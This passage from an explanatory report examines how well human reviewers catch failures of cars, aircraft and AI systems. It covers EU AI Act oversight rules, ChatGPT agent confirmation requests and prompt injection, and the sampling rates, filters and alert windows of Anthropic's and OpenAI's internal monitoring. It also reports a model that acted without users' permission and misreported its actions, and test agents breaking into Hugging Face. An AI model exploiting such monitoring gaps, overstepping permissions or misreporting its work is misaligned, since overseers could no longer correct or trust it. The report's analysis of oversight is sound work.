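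The optimistic study also has a selection problem. Drivers who turn off Autopilot in a difficult situation have usually noticed the difficulty, so a sample of these occasions contains mostly successes. It leaves out the times when a driver was looking away and, by luck, nothing went wrong. The owners were also early enthusiasts who knew cameras were recording them. The month-long study is better evidence of how behavior changes, but it had too few drivers to show how much crash risk rises.

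### People who do rescue systems

Accident reports make human performance look worse than it is because investigators rarely study successes. In 2013, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry reported that cockpit observers had seen airline crews manage an aircraft malfunction on about one normal flight in five. Almost all these flights ended safely. Even in the test-track experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle that the automation had missed.

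Crews have also handled failures they had never practiced. In January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds. Its crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. In simulations of whether the aircraft could have reached an airport, investigators allowed 35 seconds for the crew to recognize the failure and choose a course of action. That is nearly nine times as long as Boeing assumed for MCAS, even though this crew was outstanding.

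Researchers have started to study such successes more systematically. In the aviation psychology symposium's *ISAP 2021 Proceedings*, Feldman, Barshi and colleagues use voluntary safety reports to examine how operators describe actions that kept flights safe. These reports can reveal useful skills, such as preparing for a problem before it develops, but they can't establish a success rate because people choose what to report.

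The cockpit observations are stronger evidence, but they are easy to misuse. Suppose 1 million of an airline's flights have a malfunction and one of them crashes. If only 100 of the malfunctions would have caused a crash without the crew's help, the crews' miss rate for dangerous failures is 1 in 100, not 1 in a million. Most malfunctions also come with a clear alert, a checklist and plenty of time, so they are weak evidence of how crews would respond to a fast failure that looks like something else.

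The fact that people sometimes fail is a weak reason to remove them from a system. If crews prevent 99 out of 100 potential crashes, an automatic system that replaces them has to do at least as well, including in situations its designers did not foresee. Making that comparison requires data on how often the person would have succeeded, and the same data is needed to support a claim that a person will catch the system's failures.

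### The slow responders

A safety claim depends on how many people respond too late, which an average response time may not show. Suppose drivers have 7 seconds to take over and need 3 on average. Response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which a lognormal distribution describes fairly well. Under that distribution, about 2 percent of drivers take longer than 7 seconds if the standard deviation, a measure of how much the times vary, is 1.5 seconds, and almost 8 percent do if it is 3 seconds.

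Some published average response times leave out the worst cases, the drivers who never responded. If 18 of 20 drivers respond after an average of 2.7 seconds and the other two hit the obstacle without reacting, a researcher who can average only the recorded times will report 2.7 seconds, which does not reflect the 10 percent miss rate. Zhang and colleagues point out this problem in the takeover literature and say their results cannot show how much time is safe.

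Participants also learn to expect failures. Most of the 129 takeover experiments tested the same people under several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. Simulators can also slow responses, because a driver who cannot get hurt has less reason to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so it's hard to say how large either effect would be on the road.

To show with 95 percent confidence that people miss no more than 1 failure in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 trials without a miss. Each trial would need a new participant, because researchers can't fairly test how someone responds to a surprise failure they have already experienced. The experiment would therefore need more than six times as many participants as all the takeover studies combined.

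A high miss rate is much easier to establish than a low one. In the test-track experiment, 21 of 76 drivers crashed, so the true rate under those conditions probably lies between 18 and 38 percent. A manufacturer whose safety assessment assumed drivers would miss at most 1 in 100 such hazards could have learned from an experiment of this size that the assumption was false.

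## What AI laws and risk assessments claim for human review

A carmaker can test a backstop claim on a few dozen drivers before relying on it. Laws and company risk assessments for AI make similar claims about a reviewer, a person who approves, edits or rejects an AI system's output or proposed action. Five questions help to show how much such a claim amounts to:

1. Which failure should the person catch?
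2. What signal will reveal it?
3. How much time does the person have?
4. What power does the person have to stop it?
5. What evidence shows that the person will succeed?

Boeing's assessment of MCAS answered the first four. Because its answers were specific, including the four-second response time, investigators could show that some were wrong, which would have been harder with vaguer claims.

### The EU AI Act

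The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It divides responsibility for these requirements between providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them.

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

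- understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The list's strongest provisions concern the power to intervene. It sets no time limit and does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could perhaps use that requirement to demand evidence for a dangerous system, but the article does not specify any evidence.

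Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy. Some of the test-track drivers crashed even though researchers had warned them about the car's limits.

The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each wrongly accepts 1 false match in 10, and their errors are independent, 1 in 100 gets through. But two people comparing the same pair of similar faces may well make the same mistake. If their errors had what nuclear analysts call "high" dependence, the second person would accept 55 percent of the false matches the first had accepted, and about 1 in 18 of all false matches would get through. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone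 being detained.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Depending on what the logs record, a deployer might be able to work out from them how often its reviewers overruled the system, but not how often they should have overruled it.

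The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that teams asked to document their oversight point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who the reviewer is, but not the answer to any of the five questions.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must cover the people affected, the specific risks and the human oversight measures, among other things. A deployer can describe those measures accurately without knowing whether they work.

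None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, from December 2, 2027. They will apply to AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts from August 2, 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

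### "Meaningful" involvement and official discretion

Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can avoid this restriction by having a person make the decision with the system's help.

Regulators anticipated that companies might add a person just for show. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes guidance from European data-protection authorities that human involvement should be meaningful, not a token gesture, and should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. It also quotes similar guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office.

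A claim about a reviewer can therefore change which rules apply, much as Boeing's assumption about pilots changed how severe it rated an MCAS failure. In both cases, the organization that makes the claim benefits from it. Authority and competence also don't guarantee good review, since Uber's safety driver had both and still did not prevent the crash.

Public agencies often present an official's discretion as the safeguard. Green quotes documents about three American systems that do this:

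- a tool that scores reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania;
- COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend;
- the risk assessment that New Jersey courts use to help decide whom to release before trial.

Officials who use these tools can overrule a score they disagree with, but they get little or no feedback when a score is wrong. If a judge detains a defendant who would not have reoffended, nobody finds out, so the judge can't learn from the mistake.

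### When ChatGPT agent asks for permission

AI agents carry out tasks themselves, so a reviewer has to step in before the agent sends an email or makes a payment. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and work in a user's accounts. The release's safety document, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), relies on the user to help catch both ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong product, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them.

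OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase, sends an email or does anything else that affects the outside world. At that point, "users can review its actions and correct mistakes or redirect it". This design is sensible because the request comes before the harm and the agent waits for an answer, so a user, unlike a pilot or driver, can take a minute to think.

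In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation 91 percent of the time when it should have. The company considers this an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For financial transactions, important messages and changes to who can open a document, the figure was between 99.9 and 100 percent. These results show how reliably the agent asks, but users also have to notice that something is wrong:

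share of errors stopped = share where the agent asks × share of those the user catches.

If the agent asks 91 percent of the time and users catch 80 percent of the errors they are asked about, 27 percent of errors go through. Even if the agent always asked, 20 percent would. To let fewer errors through than that, OpenAI would have to help users spot them or have the agent make fewer.

Prompt injection may also weaken the signal, since an agent following an attacker's instructions might not ask, or might describe the action misleadingly. In one set of tests, run without the filters that OpenAI adds in the real product, the agent resisted 67 percent of attempts to make it fetch sensitive data and send it out. The 91 percent figure may not hold during such an attack.

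OpenAI added a "Watch Mode" that pauses its agent on sensitive sites, such as email or banking, if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Like Tesla's torque sensor, it can detect that someone is there but not that they are paying attention. OpenAI tells users in its help pages that these protections don't eliminate all risks.

A newer model can also be worse at asking for permission. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it internally. The model sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Users can't correct an action they don't know about, so OpenAI was right not to rely on them to catch these faults.

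### Who watches Claude at Anthropic

Anthropic develops the Claude models and uses them heavily for its own programming and research. In its risk reports, the company examines whether a model could sabotage that work and argues in part that someone would notice.

The first of these reports, Anthropic (2025), listed two safeguards that depend on people noticing problems: informal monitoring by staff, and checks on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By February 2026, Anthropic also listed automatic monitoring of its coding tool, security monitoring and reports from outside users. The automatic monitoring was "offline", which normally means it examines records afterwards, so it can lead to a correction but can't stop the original action. A pull request is a better place for human review because the change can wait until someone approves it.

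In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed internal monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's goals as its current mitigations. According to the newsletter savvymonk, the automatic monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week. If a person needed two minutes to check each one, the work would take about 333 hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made only a modest effort to check how reliable staff reports were and had not tested the monitoring system from end to end.

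By August, a second automatic stage was filtering out false alarms and passing about 50 cases a week to researchers who specialize in controlling AI systems, according to rud.is (2026), a personal blog. At half an hour each, those cases would take 25 hours a week, so the researchers can take every one seriously. But they never see the cases the filter wrongly discards, so they can't correct those errors, however well they review the 50.

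The monitors also check only some of the traffic. One of them covers all of the model's extended reasoning in common agent tools, but sees only the output. Another sees the prompt as well, and examines 25 percent of important actions in common coding tools and 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic that involves tools. If it picks actions independently, the chance that it examines at least one of *n* harmful actions is

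1 − (1 − share examined)ⁿ.

This is about 94 percent in the coding tools and 2 percent elsewhere for 10 harmful actions, but only 25 percent and 0.2 percent for a single one. The monitor still has to detect the problem, the filter has to let it through, and the researcher has to agree.

In another case, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had access to Claude with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so flagged exchanges never reached Anthropic's reviewers. The reviewers therefore missed all of these exchanges, however careful they were, until somebody went back to the raw transcripts.

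Human review is only part of Anthropic's argument. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, the company also relies on more general claims, including that the model is unlikely to have dangerous goals and very unlikely to be able to hide them from Anthropic's tests. If those claims are true, reviewers will rarely have sabotage to catch, so a high miss rate will do less harm, but the harm will grow if a later model behaves worse.

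Anthropic has also corrected its claims about monitoring. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that it had red-teamed (attacked to find weaknesses) only one key component of the monitoring system.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automatic classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the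 alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

This is the most specific of the developers' claims. It is also the best designed in one respect, because uncertainty leads to a pause, so staff can act before they understand what has happened. The nuclear industry's symptom-based procedures follow the same principle. The rule protects less well when staff are confident but wrong, as the Three Mile Island crew were. Staff who have seen many false alarms may also dismiss a real one well within the 30 minutes.

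Together, the two periods allow an agent to continue for up to an hour after the first concern. An agent that takes one action every 10 seconds could take 360 actions in that time. An hour may be enough for staff to stop a slow intrusion, but an agent could copy a password long before then. OpenAI therefore also needs protections that work without staff. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's own models continuously test the barriers by trying to break out, but this does not test the people who respond to alerts.

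OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviewers have more time than the staff who answer alerts, but they depend on evidence from the developers. In September, OpenAI set out how it would make a safety case for training a new model. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if the company fully carried it out. A safety case would be a good place for OpenAI to state how often it expects staff to misjudge an alert, because others could then challenge the figure.

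### Power without proof

| Claim | Failure to catch | Signal | Time | Power | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Anomalies and unexpected performance | Depends on the provider's design | Not specified | Override or stop the system | None required |
| American courts and child welfare | A misleading risk score | The score and the case file | Depends on the case | Disagree with the score | Discretion offered in place of evidence |
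| ChatGPT agent | Mistakes and prompt injections | A request for confirmation | As long as the user wants | Refuse or redirect | Agent asked in 91% of tests; users not measured |
| Anthropic's internal monitoring | Sabotage and other misbehavior | Automatic flags and staff observations | Often after the event | Reject a code change, or respond afterwards | No end-to-end test as of February 2026 |
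| OpenAI's alert rule | Likely breaches of critical security boundaries | An automatic alert | 30 minutes | Pause the activity | Target times only |

In every row, somebody has the power to intervene, probably because a company or legislature can simply grant it. Showing that people will use that power at the right moment takes much more work, and the only percentage in the last column measures the software rather than the people.

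### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some restrict decisions made entirely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. All assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. Green's first objection is that people mostly can't, which he supports with experiments on reviewers.

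His second objection, which follows from the first, is that promising human review may be enough to get a flawed tool approved. When critics call a tool inaccurate or unfair, an agency can reply that an official always makes the final decision, but this answers the critics only if the official catches the tool's errors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2016, when it let judges use COMPAS in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. If a tool later causes harm, the vendor can blame the official for not overruling it. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes the same transfer of blame.

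Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

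Other researchers share part of his concern. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, said that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

### The case for requiring oversight anyway

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that an imperfect reviewer is still useful. A caseworker may know that an applicant was in the hospital when the software recorded a missed appointment, and someone who wants to contest a decision needs a person with the power to change it. People also notice problems that nobody thought to test for. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The AI Act requires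 reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support so that they can notice such problems and correct them.

Whether this answers Green depends on what the agency would have done without reviewers. Suppose software wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people a year, and reviewers correct 50 of those decisions. If the agency would have used the software anyway, the reviewers spare 50 people a year. But suppose the agency adopted the software only because human review was promised, and its caseworkers had previously made 30 wrongful refusals a year. Then the promise has led to 20 more wrongful refusals a year, because 50 remain after review.

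The second defense is that a law can't set a miss rate in advance. The AI Act covers uses as different as exam grading and border control, and a rate tolerable for one use would be unacceptable for another. For many decisions nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can count the errors. Companies might also meet a fixed target by testing reviewers on easy cases.

These are good reasons not to write a single number into the law, but it could still require deployers to measure what they can, as EASA has proposed for aircraft manufacturers. The AI Act could have asked deployers to record how they checked their assumptions about reviewers, at least for uses where the right answer eventually becomes known.

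One weakness of Green's remedy is that the people who approve an agency's evidence are also reviewers, and they may approve it without enough scrutiny. But they have weeks to decide instead of minutes, and they can ask for data. An agency or company that would not use a system without a reviewer, as with Uber's car, should have evidence that the review works before using the system. Requiring this evidence would be excessive if the system is already safe enough without a reviewer.

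## Experiments on people reviewing AI output

Researchers can measure how well people catch an AI system's errors by giving them output with known errors and counting how many they correct. They have done this with radiologists reading scans and physicians checking drafted messages, and the reviewers often missed more than half of the errors. Results vary with the kind of error, the reviewer's experience and whether reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

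### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (normal) to 5 (very likely cancer). In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

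| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so these figures show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a deployed tool. They are not miss rates for a working clinic. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably increased the radiologists' trust. The radiologists also never graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of each gap may reflect help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones.

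AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small 2026 experiment in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases. The readers found a median of 71 percent of these cancers without the tool and 39 percent with it.

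False marks did much less damage. In the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared more patients with the tool than without it (39 percent versus 21 percent), perhaps because the tool gave some marks low scores. A safety assessment should therefore estimate separately how often reviewers accept the AI's false alarms and how often they miss problems it leaves unmarked.

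False AI marks can mislead inexperienced readers of medical scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 percent to 23 percent. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable with or without the false marks.

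### Checking text from language models

Physicians increasingly review replies to patients that a language model has drafted. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians checked drafts containing planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and were about as likely to notice an omission as a factual error.

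That is slightly surprising, because omissions should be harder to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with legal work, explains the difficulty. A lawyer can check that a cited case exists, but nothing in a brief shows that the AI left out an important precedent. The lawyer would have to redo the research to find it, so the paper concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch such errors even in principle.

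Reviewers can catch an omission only if they know independently what the text should contain. For example, a physician who has read the patient's question can notice that the draft answers only half of it. But companies often adopt AI so that nobody has to work this out.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers of a good AI system see few errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that in one set of AI-written clinical summaries, 1.47 percent of cases contained invented content and 3.45 percent contained omissions. Such low rates create a problem because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

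*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this effect with the luggage-like images described earlier. WBUR (2011) reported a similar example from Wolfe's later work on X-rays of bags. The game results come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

| Search | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
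|---|---|---|
| Luggage-like images | 7% (target in half the images) | 30% (1 in 100) |
| X-rays of bags | About 20% (half the bags) | 40 to 45% (1 in 50) |
| Mammograms | 12% (half the cases) | 30% (about 1 in 100) |
| Illegal items in a game | 8% (each item in more than 1% of cases) | 73% (each item in less than 0.15%) |

The mammogram figures are the most relevant to professional reviewers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1 percent of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session.

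The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during ordinary work. All six later found seven of those 15 in the laboratory, so those seven were visible to people who expected to see cancer. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways too, but radiologists probably had more reason to be careful with patients they believed were real.

The effect does not require laziness. Suppose a faint spot appears ten times as often in mammograms with cancer as in those without. By Bayes' rule,

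odds of cancer after seeing the spot = odds before × 10.

If half the patients have cancer, the spot raises the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91 percent. If 1 patient in 100 has it, the spot raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9 percent. A radiologist who dismisses the spot in the second case will usually be right but will miss some cancers. People searching for rare targets also tend to stop looking sooner.

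If Evans's miss rates applied to AI output, a more accurate AI would still leave fewer undetected errors. In 1,000 outputs, reviewers would miss 60 errors if half the outputs were wrong, and 3 if 1 in 100 was wrong. Making errors 50 times rarer would therefore make undetected errors only 20 times rarer.

### Recommendations that discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would correct an AI that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). In the experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. About a third worked without AI, another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got them from a "generic"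 AI that favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally. Without AI, they tended to favor women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans, and the generic AI turned the preference for women into a preference for men.

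Yet the overseers often rejected the AI's recommendations. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Because the overseers still let the discrimination through, a high rejection rate is poor evidence of effective review.

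The experiment gave participants little reason to override the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. In later interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The result might have been different if an employer had told participants to prevent discrimination and checked whether they did.

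Green's doubts about oversight rest partly on experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, a computer scientist. In one, published in 2019, online participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and could not reliably judge when the score was accurate. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were not judges, who know more about such cases.

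### People and AI together, compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experiments on whether people and AI perform better together. They used Hedges' *g*, which puts results from different tasks on one scale:

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

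with a small correction for sample size. The combination beat people working alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). It tended to outperform both where people were better than the AI, and to fall short where the AI was better.

Most of those experiments predate today's language models. An update by the same researchers in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure means that the average combined score falls at about the 36th percentile of the better one's scores alone.

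In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those who had a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Having the model barely improved physicians' scores, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

A reviewer who lowers the average score can still be a useful backstop. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a reviewer fixes 4 of the 10 errors but wrongly changes 9 of the correct answers, leaving 85 correct. If the 4 errors would have killed someone and the 9 changes only cause delay, the review is well worth having. A safety assessment therefore has to count both the errors a reviewer fixes and the errors they introduce, and consider how much harm each would cause.

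The update also has limits. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers personally checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence in favor of people working with AI comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe.

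The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and the two methods correctly cleared healthy women equally often.

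ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12 percent. That is the trial's central estimate, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers in exchange for less work, so the trial met its goal without proving a reduction.

The design made much better use of radiologists than simply asking them to approve the AI's answers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

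1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but first read the images without the AI's marks.
4. For scores of 8 and above, they then looked at any areas the AI had marked.
5. Radiologists made the final decision and could refer difficult cases to a meeting.

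This sorting partly solved the problem of rare targets. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in 1 in 14 mammograms in the highest-risk group, compared with about 1 in 160 across all those screened with AI. That small group contained 85 percent of the cancers they found. Lång and colleagues had intended this, because they expected that knowing the risk would make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms over low-risk ones.

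The disadvantage is that radiologists have even less reason to expect cancer when the AI wrongly gives a low score. They found one cancer in about 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. The trial also counted later diagnoses in this group, and there were too few misses to push the overall result past the agreed limit.

MASAI tested one AI system at one Swedish center, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. It did not compare radiologists using AI with the AI alone or measure how many of the AI's errors they corrected. It supports the claim that the whole AI-supported procedure is about as safe as reading by two radiologists, which is what a hospital needs to know. Anyone relying on reviewers to catch a particular AI failure needs different evidence.

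### What helped reviewers

Having reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer has some of the best experimental support. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing participants the computer's marks immediately with letting them search the image first. Searching first reduced misses without adding false alarms. When participants could choose whether to call up the marks, few did.

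The drawback is that a reviewer who does the whole task first saves little time. A lawyer who researches every question before reading an AI's brief might as well write the brief. The MASAI trial saved time in a different way, by having one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms, which cut the number of readings by 44 percent.

The evidence on explanations conflicts. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Both findings can be true, because if most of the AI's advice is right, an explanation that persuades people to accept more of it will raise their average score even if they also accept more of the errors.

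A second reviewer seems to help modestly. Wolfe's team found that having two people search together did not solve the low-prevalence problem, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than individuals. In real screening, a second radiologist finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues. Two radiologists together find about 5 per 1,000, so the gain is useful, but it is much smaller than we would expect if their errors were independent.

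A second AI cannot easily replace a human reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested language models as judges of AI-written clinical notes and found that they were especially poor at noticing omissions. Five kinds of adjustment, including changing the instructions and letting the judges vote several times, did not make them reliable enough to judge individual notes.

Making targets more common reduces misses but increases false alarms. Both happened when Wolfe's team used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, the only one of seven methods they tried that helped. In an experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting fake targets almost tripled the false alarms. That would be unacceptable in cancer screening, but it might be worthwhile for someone approving an AI agent's payments, where a false alarm may waste only a few minutes.

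The evidence for training is weaker. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent studies suggest physicians may benefit more from language models when they also learn how AI works. A warning alone is probably not enough, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had received one.

Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his study, but his experiment did not test this. A system that flags doubtful outputs may also make people less careful with the rest, as happened with the unmarked cancers in the 2026 mammography experiment. If reviewers caught 71 percent of errors without flagging, and with flagging caught 95 percent of flagged errors and 39 percent of unflagged ones, flagging would help only if the system flagged more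 than 57 percent of its own errors.

### Reviewing an output and taking over a vehicle

Reviewers and drivers can both look at a problem and fail to act on it. When the mammography tool had missed a cancer, readers using it moved their eyes to new points only slightly less often than when they worked alone (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47), yet they found barely half as many of these cancers. More than a quarter of the test-track drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. The time a reviewer keeps a document open is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its errors, just as a camera pointed at a driver's eyes gives weak evidence that the driver will react to an obstacle.

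Rarity also affects both groups. Drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

Reviewers usually have more time than drivers because they don't have to respond to the output immediately, but more time does not always help, and it did not at Three Mile Island. In the search experiments, people missed rare targets even when they could look for as long as they liked, and forcing them to respond more slowly did not help.

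Reviewers may also have a harder time than drivers noticing that something is wrong. A driver can recognize a stopped truck whether or not the car is going to brake, but an invented fact in a well-written message can look exactly like a true one. A driver who misses the truck also finds out immediately, whereas in MASAI it took two years of follow-up to learn which women had later developed a cancer that screening had not found.

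## Records of human review in deployed AI systems

Outside experiments, nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so companies mostly record what is easy to count, such as how long reviewers take and how often they approve outputs. These records are rarely enough to calculate the share of errors that reviewers miss, but they can show that reviewers had no realistic chance of catching an error. Incident records can also show how long an error went unnoticed.

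### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

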